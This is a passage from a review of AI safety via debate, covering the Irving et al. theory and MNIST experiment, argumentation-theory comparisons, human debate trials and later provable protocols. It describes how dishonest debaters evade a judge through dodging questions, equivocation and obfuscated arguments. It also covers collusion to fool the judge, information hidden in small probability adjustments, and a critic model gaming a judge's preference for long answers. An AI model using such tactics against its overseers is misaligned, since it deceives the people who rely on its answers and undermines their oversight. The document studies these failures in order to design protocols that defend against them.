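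The theorem lets the designer choose a suitable judge for each problem and assumes that the judge is never biased or confused, so it does not show that people can judge debates well. A person who already believes a false statement may reject every argument against it. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) says that the assumption of unlimited computing power is too strong. A real debater may know that a count is wrong without being able to tell which half contains the error, a problem the next section discusses.

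### The MNIST experiment

In 2018, language models were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge, and they could not falsify them.

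The debaters' moves came from a search program, not from trained models. The program chose each move after simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, with full access to the judge. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two named digits. The program tried all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. In the other version, the liar named no digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

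| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar names no digit | Honest wins, liar names a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the headline result, which used six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Part of this rise may come from an easier task, because the judge chooses among ten digits when it works alone but between two when the liar has named one. The comparison is fairer when the liar names no digit, since the judge then chooses among ten with or without debate. In that version, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4%.

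Making the liar name a digit works like a commitment the speaker cannot retract. If the liar doesn't have to name one, it can adapt the lie to the pixels already shown. The order of play also mattered. With four pixels and no named digit, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first.

The experiment shows that an honest player can have an advantage over a liar when both choose evidence for a weak judge. But the debaters could not make false statements or misleading arguments, which are the main dangers in a verbal debate.

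### The rules side by side

The table compares the parts of a dialogue system, as Prakken describes them, with the 2018 protocol.

| Part | Dialogue system for persuasion | AI debate (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A proposition that one party defends and the other doubts or denies | A question to which each debater gives an answer |
| Protocol | Specifies the legal moves at each point, such as claims, challenges and concessions | Allows any short statement |
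| Commitments | Rules update a public record after each move | No record; the judge may hold earlier statements against a debater |
| Turns | A rule says who speaks next, and may allow several moves in a turn | The debaters alternate, one statement at a time |
| Termination | No legal move remains | The debaters reach the limit, or one resigns |
| Outcome | Commitments, the status of the moves or a third party may determine the winner | The judge picks the winner |

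Because the judge picks the winner, AI debate is conflict resolution in Prakken's sense, and a debater can lose without conceding. The 2018 protocol has no duty to concede like the one in the closing rule of pragma-dialectics. A debater may keep defending a statement that has turned out to be false, with no penalty unless the judge counts it against the debater. The protocol relies instead on the opponent, who can win by exposing the falsehood.

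If only one debater can win, each has a reason to expose the other's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but they had no independent test of honesty on which to base the reward. Without such a test, the debaters could cooperate by telling lies that fit together.

The protocol also has no rule for who carries the burden of proof. If Anna and Ben were AI debaters and the judge thought a loan and a gift equally likely, the judge would still have to pick one. Irving and colleagues would let a debater answer that nobody can know, as long as it argues successfully for this. Otherwise, a debater could plead ignorance on every question. In the holiday example, a debater might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. The opponent could win by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

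An incentive to win also leaves a debater free to make choices the judge may not want. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that several true arguments may be good enough to win, so a debater can choose among them for some other purpose. They study a later protocol in which one debater reports a series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can adjust each report slightly and still win, using the adjustments to convey information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the verdict is correct.

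### When does the truth win?

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model of such games. In its "debate game", both debaters know the facts, choose their answers at the same time, and then take turns arguing. The judge can run one check on the facts, such as comparing two restaurants' menus, before the debaters receive their payoffs. The debater with the higher payoff wins, and that debater's answer becomes the result. The game is "truth-promoting" if optimal play by both debaters always leads to the correct answer.

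To find out when this happens, Kovařík and Carey analysed a simple case called feature debate, modelled on the MNIST game. The world consists of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number f that depends on them. Each debater may reveal the true values of N features, one per argument. Kovařík and Carey leave out false statements because the judge could check a disputed feature and penalise the liar.

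The judge ends with an estimate f̂, the expected value of f given the revealed features. The judge does not allow for the fact that the debaters chose which features to show. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first receives

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second receives −u₁. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate therefore wins.

If f depends on no more than N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If f depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this kind of debate can go wrong. In the examples below, a car has passed three safety checks, the judge thought the car was equally likely to pass or fail each one, and each debater can reveal two features.

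- An unfair question needs more evidence on one side. Suppose the judge asks whether the car passed all three checks. The honest debater can reveal only two passes, while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts such as the colour of the seats. The judge's estimate stops at one half, so both debaters do best by answering one half, although the correct answer is 1.
- An unstable question stays open until the last fact is known. Suppose the judge asks whether the number of passed checks is odd. The estimate remains one half until all three results are public, and either debater can prevent this by revealing none of them. If the judge instead expects most checks to be failed, each revealed pass can swing the judge from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other.
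- A question with distracting evidence allows stalling. One debater reveals that the manufacturer recalled this model, and the other has to spend a turn showing that a garage fixed the fault. With enough such problems, the honest debater runs out of turns.

A designer can test for some of these failures by changing who speaks first. If this changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

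Debate does better when the pieces of evidence are independent. The judge can then give each piece a weight and add the weights on a log-odds scale, where zero means an even chance, so the order of speaking makes no difference. Suppose the evidence for a claim has weights 3, 2 and 1, the evidence against it has weights 2 and 1, and the judge starts at zero. If each debater has two turns, both use their strongest evidence, and the judge ends at (3 + 2) − (2 + 1) = 2, a probability of about 88%. All the evidence together would give 3, or about 95%. The error on this scale is the difference between the total weights of the evidence each side left unsaid, here 1 − 0 = 1.

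Kovařík and Carey also prove that debates can be approximately right before all the facts are revealed if some features matter much less than others in a known way. Their positive results assume a judge who knows the true probabilities and calculates correctly. They suggest next studying biased judges and debaters who can make broader claims than "this feature has this value".

### Where did the design come from?

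There is almost no surviving evidence that argumentation theory influenced the 2018 design. Irving and colleagues cite no work on argument games. They compare their method with legal argument and competitive debating, but say that they found it while trying to understand amplification, a method proposed by Christiano in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and an AI system answers them.

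In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving describes how he arrived at the idea of debate. He had imagined training one system to explain another's answers, and a further system to explain those explanations, but the chain seemed endless. Then AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, showed how well machines could learn a game in which one side wins and the other loses. Irving realised that the chain would become such a game if the second system looked for flaws in the answer and the next looked for flaws in that criticism. In *Advisor games*, Christiano described a similar game, in which a human judge hears a friendly and a hostile adviser without knowing which is which.

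Complexity theorists had studied similar contests much earlier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the idea to work by Chandra and others in 1981, and to a 1997 model by Feige and Kilian in which two systems with unlimited computing power argue before an efficient judge. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) cites a 1995 paper on "debate systems" by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor, so the word "debate" was already in use in the field by then. Irving and colleagues cite none of these earlier papers and take the result they need from a textbook.

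Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say in *Writeup*, a progress report on their debate research, that a conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired cross-examination, a later addition to AI debate. It does look like a borrowing from courts or argument games, though.

Kovařík and Carey cite argumentation theory, saying that Prakken's 2006 review offers a language particularly suitable for their purposes. Like his model, theirs has a communication language, a protocol and a termination condition. They also borrow his term for commitment rules, "effect rules", but use it only when proposing future work in which a debater could lose by contradicting an earlier commitment. None of their theorems uses such rules.

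They set Dung's argument graphs aside as "less relevant" for two reasons. The first is that his theory concerns reasoning in which people can retract claims. This isn't very convincing, since the judge in a feature debate also abandons conclusions when new evidence appears. The second, stronger reason is that his theory takes the arguments and their structure as given, whereas they want to connect arguments to facts about the world. An argument can be justified in one of Dung's graphs even if its premises are false.

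## What stops an AI debater from shifting its ground or arguing without end?

The 2018 protocol relies on the honest debater to expose a false statement, which is hard if the dishonest debater never commits to one. In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI studied how dishonest debaters avoid being exposed, using people in place of AI systems. One debater told the truth about a tricky physics question, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means. A typical question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

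In the early debates, the debaters could write whatever they liked. These debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each one.

### The tactics and the rules that answered them

Dishonest debaters often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. When one honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density, the dishonest opponent asked what "varying" meant and added another question. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. Some dishonest debaters set up the problem so that each of their claims was true but together the claims pointed to the wrong answer.

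Barnes and colleagues changed the rules as they found each tactic, and Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe further changes.

| Tactic | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Each round concerns one disputed claim |
| Controlling how the judge sees the problem | Both debaters make a case at the same time, and each may attack the other's |
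| Making true claims that suggest a false conclusion | A debater may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing what an earlier statement meant | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question again and again | A debater must pay points to continue |
| Claiming too much certainty | The score depends on the accuracy of stated probabilities |
| Giving a long argument with an error nobody can find | None |

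The rule on certainty deals with a liar who puts the chance of an event at 99.99% when an honest debater would say 98%. If the judge picked the better answer once the outcome was known, the liar would win 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the liar gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater when the event happens but loses about 5.3 when it doesn't, and so scores lower on average.

In the 2019 version of the rounds, each debater supports a position with two to four sub-claims in at most 250 characters, then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater may concede an objection, which then becomes part of their argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate, so a debater who challenges an objection may lose the debate because of it.

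Walton and Krabbe's permissive game also makes players concede or challenge each premise, and a concession adds to the speaker's commitments. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a concession mainly gives the judge information. If the debate ends because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge should assume that each objection would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues doubt this assumption. A liar with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that. The honest debater will challenge it only if this offers better odds than conceding, so a concession may show only that the debater was avoiding risk. Before settling on these rules, Barnes and colleagues considered "various formal argumentation styles", but they don't say which, so it is unclear whether they looked at argument games.

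### Making it costly to go on

In Prakken's games, a player can stall by asking "why?" forever without penalty. Under Barnes and Christiano's "recursion payments", the debaters say after each round whether they will give up a little of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next topic. If both will, one of them is picked at random to choose it.

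A debater can also win by making a single turn very long. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, restored the balance between solver and critic, but also left the critic less room to explain a real flaw clearly.

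The limits did not make the critic argue well either. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type and capitals, in which the critic insisted that the solution had a catastrophic flaw.

### How cross-examination works

Suppose the question is whether a tub overflows when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in it. A dishonest debater argues that the iceberg sinks lower, so it displaces more water and the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the iceberg doesn't displace more. The dishonest debater uses whichever meaning suits the step under attack. An honest debater can point this out, but in practice judges often failed to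 follow the explanation.

Under the 2019 rules, a debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument.

1. The questioner picks an earlier claim, objection or answer, and writes a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent, saved just after the opponent made that statement. The copy knows nothing about the debate since then.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters, outside the main debate.
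4. The questioner may ask several times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The copies cannot communicate with one another.

The honest debater asks a copy of the liar whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it says "ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the judge can see the contradiction. If the copies refuse to answer, the honest debater can quote the refusal when the liar next relies on the statement.

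A debater who contradicts itself can lose the whole debate. The judge must assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so convincing evidence that a debater has lied or misled is enough to decide against it. Both debaters could be lying, but Barnes and colleagues reply that the assumption only has to make honesty the best strategy. They worry, though, that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a dishonest system no reason to lie a little less, which could make honesty hard to learn.

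Developers can save a copy of an AI model but not of a person, so players in the human debates could instead go back to the earlier statement, settle what it meant and replay the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues also planned to bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, but they had not tried this when they wrote. They report that cross-examination seemed to help, but they give examples, not measurements.

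There is also a theoretical reason to expect cross-examination to help. In the mathematical model where the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. A full description of one stage of such a computation may be too long for the judge to read, so any short description is ambiguous. The honest debater can ask copies of the liar about single digits of the full description and use the answers to work out which part of the computation to challenge.

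But training could be unstable. A lying debater does best when its opponent can't predict its answers but its own copies answer consistently. These conditions conflict if both debaters are copies of the same model, and Barnes and colleagues think the game may then have no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone).

Holland and colleagues have since had the cross-examiner also look for reports that lean the same way over many rounds. This limits the small adjustments a debater can make to its reports and still win, but it gives the judge more work and does not guarantee that the transcript is free of hidden information.

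### Commitments with and without a memory

A commitment store records what a player said but does not settle what the player meant. "The iceberg's displacement increases" would be the same entry under either meaning, so a referee checking for contradictions would find none if the debater switched between them. Cross-examination makes the debater choose a meaning before it knows which one it will need.

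AI debate punishes contradiction more harshly than most argument games do. In Mackenzie's DC, a player with conflicting commitments must withdraw one but can carry on, which is one answer to the problem of retraction. A contradiction in AI debate is closer to one in Walton and Krabbe's rigorous game, where a player who contradicts itself loses. This penalty is reasonable if one debater has been honest throughout. But an honest debater can also contradict itself, and a reader of Barnes and colleagues' report pointed out that an opponent could cause this by asking a question so obscure that two honest copies of the debater would answer it differently.

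Cross-examination suits questions whose purpose the questioner wants to hide, like those the prosecutor asked the student witness. Prakken's reply rules exclude such questions, but Mackenzie's "question" move allows them. The prosecutor had to ask hers in an order that looked harmless. An AI debater can ask more directly, because the copy it questions has not seen the part of the debate where the answer will matter.

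Prakken observed that rules about replies let players return to earlier points, while rules about commitments are better at keeping a player's whole position consistent. He left open how far one game could combine these strengths. The OpenAI rules roughly combine the two, since each round follows one line of replies and cross-examination tests whether a debater is consistent across lines. Nothing in Barnes and colleagues' account suggests they took this from him.

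### Errors that neither debater can find

Cross-examination works against a dishonest debater who changes position, but not against one who sticks to an argument too large for anyone to check. Elizabeth Barnes discovered this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued from Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) that one pipe squirts farther, and as the honest debater she could not find the mistake.

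Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with an error that neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know the conclusion is false. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Efficient tests show it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors.

The following is a slightly tidied version of their example. If a number is not prime, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The liar claims that RSA-2048 is prime, picks a number X below its square root, and offers two sub-claims:

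- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but it can't always tell which. If it could, it could factor RSA-2048 by repeating the process. If the liar picks X so that the two are equally likely to be false, the honest debater has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it ends up attacking a true statement, and if it guesses right, the liar splits the range again. After 20 splits, the chance that the honest debater is still attacking a false statement is about one in a million, and it would take roughly 1,000 splits to reach a single number. Counting the primes up to a billion also meant splitting a range repeatedly, but there the honest debater could count the primes in each half.

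A rule could require a debater to concede if it cannot name a flaw in its opponent's argument. The closing rule of pragma-dialectics works much like this, and Barnes and colleagues had also treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Under such a rule, the honest debater would have to concede that RSA-2048 is prime, even though it can prove that the number is not prime.

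Reversing the rule doesn't help. If the judge rejected an argument whenever the opponent claimed it contained a hidden error, the liar could make the same claim about the honest debater's proof that the primality test works. A judge who checked a few steps would find no error in the honest proof and would almost never find the one in the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a proof about a primality test is far easier to find than a factor of a huge number. The judge could then treat the liar's failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof. Other obfuscated arguments lack such an obvious weakness, and there is a general method for making them.

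To defend a false claim F, the liar chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A then F". In logic, a conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false, but nobody knows which. The liar then splits each assertion in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. The table shows that only one of the four resulting claims is false. The symbol ⇒ means "if … then".

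| What is actually the case | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

After n rounds of splitting, there are 2ⁿ claims and still only one error. Cross-examination does not expose the error, because the liar's copies don't know where it is either and can answer consistently.

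Barnes and Christiano found that they could build similar arguments, in ordinary language, for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments did not look very different from these. Two of their honest arguments had each reached about 30 claims when less than half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

They conclude that debate between systems with limited computing power may be trustworthy only when an argument is small enough to search for a single error, or when it still holds despite a few errors. Much of what experts know meets neither condition. An expert may rely on experience or concepts that a layperson lacks, and an argument the layperson could follow may be too long for the expert to spot mistakes in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI systems.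 A computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but too long to write out in a form people can judge, so the debaters can explore only one path through it. Some later protocols provably avoid this problem under conditions described in the next section.

### Leaving the debate undecided

The judge could decline to choose a winner if neither a failure to find a flaw nor a suspicion of one should decide the debate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan for debate that allows such "graceful failures", in which a debate may go undecided if neither side gives a complete and convincing argument. The plan also drops the tree of sub-claims, so the judge weighs the whole exchange and learns from practice questions with known answers.

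In the RSA-2048 case, the honest debater would no longer have to lose, but the liar would get a draw when it ought to lose. Barnes and colleagues had already listed forcing a draw as a possible dishonest strategy, and a liar who can do this at will can keep the judge from learning the answer. The experiments in the Anthropic update don't show how serious this problem is, because their judge always had to choose between two answers.

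A designer might discourage such draws by making both debaters lose if the debate is inconclusive. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020), Vojtěch Kovařík gives an example of how this could backfire. A debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater speaks up if confusion leads to a draw, but if confusion makes both debaters lose, it does better to stay silent, and the judge never hears about the flaw.

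### Rewarding a debater who concedes

In an ordinary zero-sum debate, a debater who is losing has no reason to concede, because one more lie might work. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposes scoring every turn separately so that conceding is better than lying. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns until the debate stops at random or neither has more to say. The judge assesses each new objection as if nobody will answer it. A debater who makes an apparently decisive objection gets 1 point, and the other loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0.

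Suppose a man asks what to do with $100 he has found.

| Turn | What happens | First debater's total | Second debater's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first suggests buying a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The second objects that he may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests doughnuts for his colleagues | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that his colleagues avoid doughnuts | −1 | −1 |
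| 4 | The second concedes | −1 | −1 |

The penalty for a refuted objection has to be larger than the reward for raising it. Suppose a debater can either concede, for 0 points, or raise a false but convincing objection, for 1 point, and let r be the chance that the opponent refutes the objection before the debate ends. With a penalty of 2, the debater can expect 1 − 2r points from objecting, which is worse than conceding if r is above one half. With a penalty of 1, it can expect 1 − r, which is never worse than conceding, so it has no incentive to concede.

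The scheme assumes that every bad argument has a decisive objection that a debater can find and the judge will accept. It would not help the honest debater in the RSA-2048 case, because nobody can tell which of the liar's sub-claims is false.

In the comments on Demski's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the new scoring could make matters worse. Under that scoring, an honest debater too does better to concede than to object if the opponent has more than an even chance of answering the objection with a convincing lie. The first debater can then open with a lie and go unchallenged. Demski agreed that this was "really bad", and that the chance of such an answer must always be below one half.

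Shah also argued that the change was unnecessary. A losing debater in a zero-sum game may keep lying, but it will not necessarily win. If some honest arguments have no convincing answer, honesty can win under ordinary scoring, provided the debate is long enough. If every argument has a convincing answer, nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only stable outcome.

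Demski conceded that the claimed benefit needed "pretty weird assumptions", under which debate would probably fail anyway, and added a note to the post saying so. Shah withdrew a separate claim that Demski's assumptions would guarantee a breakdown into checkable steps. Demski still hoped that true objections might be easier to find during training than convincing lies, even if both always exist. But that advantage would come from the training process, and the scoring rule cannot supply it alone.

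Non-zero-sum scoring also makes collusion more attractive. Under Demski's rule, each successful objection lowers the debaters' combined score by one point, so their total is highest if neither ever objects. Demski compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by hurting the other but both do better if they hold back. The judge might not notice the collusion, because two honest debaters would behave the same way, with one giving a good answer and the other conceding immediately. Kovařík warns more generally that whenever rewards are not fully opposed, debaters weigh the value of exposing a flaw against their combined reward.

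Opposed rewards do not rule out collusion either. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting debate training with models that do not yet collude, and using rewards that discourage collusion.

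## Can the rules guarantee that a false claim loses?

Opposed rewards give each debater a reason to expose the other's lies, but they don't help against an obfuscated argument, whose error neither debater can find. Since 2023, researchers have designed three protocols and proved that lying does not pay under them, each time on certain conditions. Their proofs have two halves. A protocol is complete if a debater with a true claim can win, and sound if a false claim loses, or loses often enough to be a bad bet. (Prakken's "soundness" is different. It means that the proponent wins only if the players' statements, true or false, justify his claim.)

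### Writing out the whole argument

In the 2018 theorem, both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows how an honest debater can win with a realistic amount. In that paper, a debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less.

In the simplest protocol, the first debater writes out every step of its argument, the second points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can go through the steps one at a time and predict how a person would judge each, so it will find any error, even if the first debater is lying and has unlimited computing power. The judge makes the same small number of judgments however long the argument is.

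People often disagree, so a second version lets the debaters argue about probabilities. Suppose an AI debater reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. It leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would see a flaw in it. If the other debater objects, human raters look at the study. The first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise loses. This version saves effort only if small shifts in people's judgments cannot add up to a large change in the final answer.

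Both versions work only for arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. A debater defending a large computer program would have to document why every part of it works. The 2018 protocol avoided this requirement by following a single path through the argument, but that left it open to obfuscated arguments.

### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also follows a single path. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true instead of attacking them. Alice picks one of his estimates, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim further. She gains if she is right about the direction of his error and loses if she is wrong, and the amount depends on the size of the error. The early rounds test Bob's estimate for a claim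 against his later estimates for its parts. In the last round, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

Bob can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because none of ten ranges of numbers contains a factor. Bob knows that the number is not prime, so one of her ten statements about the ranges must be false. Neither debater can tell which, so Bob gives each statement a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that one of these estimates is too low, she gains a little nine times in ten and loses a lot the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing.

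An honest Alice knows the answers to all her sub-claims. If Bob gives her true claim a low probability, she keeps following his largest error until he contradicts himself or the judge. The rewards grow each round, so this final gain outweighs any earlier losses.

Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims cannot change the conclusion much. Otherwise Bob could be badly wrong about the claim while being only slightly wrong about each part. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses on average even if it is correct, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

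The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get a few wrong. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply, which may differ for each strategy. The proof shows that a good reply exists and that Bob can compute it with moderately more effort than Alice. It gives no practical way to find that reply, since each step of the construction requires the true answers. The bound on Bob's effort also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so Alice has to split a claim into only a few.

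The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it.

### A penalty for fragile arguments

In 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "the claim is true if most of the sub-claims are true". They also fix the number of rounds, d, and a limit, ρ, on how sensitive Alice's argument may be to errors. The debate then goes as follows:

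1. Alice says whether the original claim is true or false.
2. She splits it into q sub-claims and marks each one true or false. If the agreed rule does not turn these marks into the answer she gave, she loses at once.
3. Bob works out how sensitive the result is to errors in her marks. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses at once.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities explained below. Alice's mark for it becomes the answer she must defend, and the debate returns to step 2.
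5. After d rounds, the judge checks the one sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if her mark agrees with the judge's verdict, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Suppose Alice's research paper relies on a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 published studies on it, or at least 50, are correct and support it. Alice marks 66 of the studies, or two-thirds, as meeting both conditions. If most of the 99 don't meet them, then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her marks are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a wrong mark. For any number of studies, if Alice marks two-thirds of them and no more than half meet the conditions, his chance is at least (2/3 − 1/2) ÷ 2/3 = 1/4.

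If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 studies support the assumption, a single wrong mark could make her claim false. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. With a limit of 4, he only has to show that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses without anyone reading a study.

| Agreed rule | Studies Alice marks as supporting | Fewest wrong marks if her claim is false | Bob's chance of picking a wrong mark | Sensitivity |
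|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 | 99 | 50 | at least 51% | 2.0 |
| Most of 99 | 66 | 17 | at least 26% | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 | 50 | 1 | at least 2% | 50 |
| All 99 | 99 | 1 | at least 1% | 99 |

### Sensitivity and the chance of catching a lie

In these examples, the sensitivity is one divided by Bob's lowest chance of picking a wrong mark. The general definition covers rules in which some sub-claims matter more than others. A set of sub-claims is critical if reversing Alice's marks on exactly that set would reverse the result. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight, t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q.

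If Alice marks 66 studies as supporting, every critical set contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 is enough. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she marks 50, each of the 50 is a critical set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50. Mathematicians call this quantity fractional block sensitivity, a term from query complexity, which studies how much of an input an algorithm has to read. Li and colleagues found that the quantity is equivalent to the corrected definition of stability in prover-estimator debate.

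Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. If Alice's current answer is false, some of her marks must be wrong, because correct marks would have given the correct answer under the agreed rule. Reversing exactly the wrong marks would correct her answer, so the sub-claims she marked wrongly form a critical set, and their weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrongly marked sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

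Alice now has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. After d rounds, the judge will find against her if Bob has picked a wrong mark every time, so

P(Alice loses) ≥ (1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a false claim has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each run of the debate. That is low, so the debaters repeat the debate many times. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim. A false claim survives N runs with probability at most (1 − ρ⁻ᵈ)ᴺ. About ρᵈ × ln(1/δ) runs are enough to bring this below a small number δ. In this example, 293 runs are enough for δ = 1%.

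If Alice splits each claim into 99 parts for three rounds, the complete argument has 99³ = 970,299 branches. The judge would look at one branch in each of the 293 runs, or about one in every 3,300 branches. A higher limit lets Alice use more delicate arguments but requires more runs.

### Honesty on every question

Telling the truth works for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob's recipe works whatever Alice does, so Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. In game theory the term usually means that no other strategy ever does better, which isn't quite true of Bob's recipe. If he happened to know which study was false, he would do better to pick that one. But unlike in prover-estimator debate, he never needs to know anything about Alice's strategy, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

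The guarantee also holds for each question separately, so every false claim has at least a ρ⁻ᵈ chance of losing each run. Under an average guarantee, a debater could be right on 99% of questions and still be wrong on the 1% that mattered most.

Bob only has to understand how the parts of the argument fit together, not judge whether any study is sound. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, is a plain-language account of the earlier protocol. In the comments on it, Irving wrote that Bob must know what Alice knows, or she could hide things from him. The new recipe does not have this requirement. A simple program could probably carry it out, which raises the question of whether a second debater is necessary.

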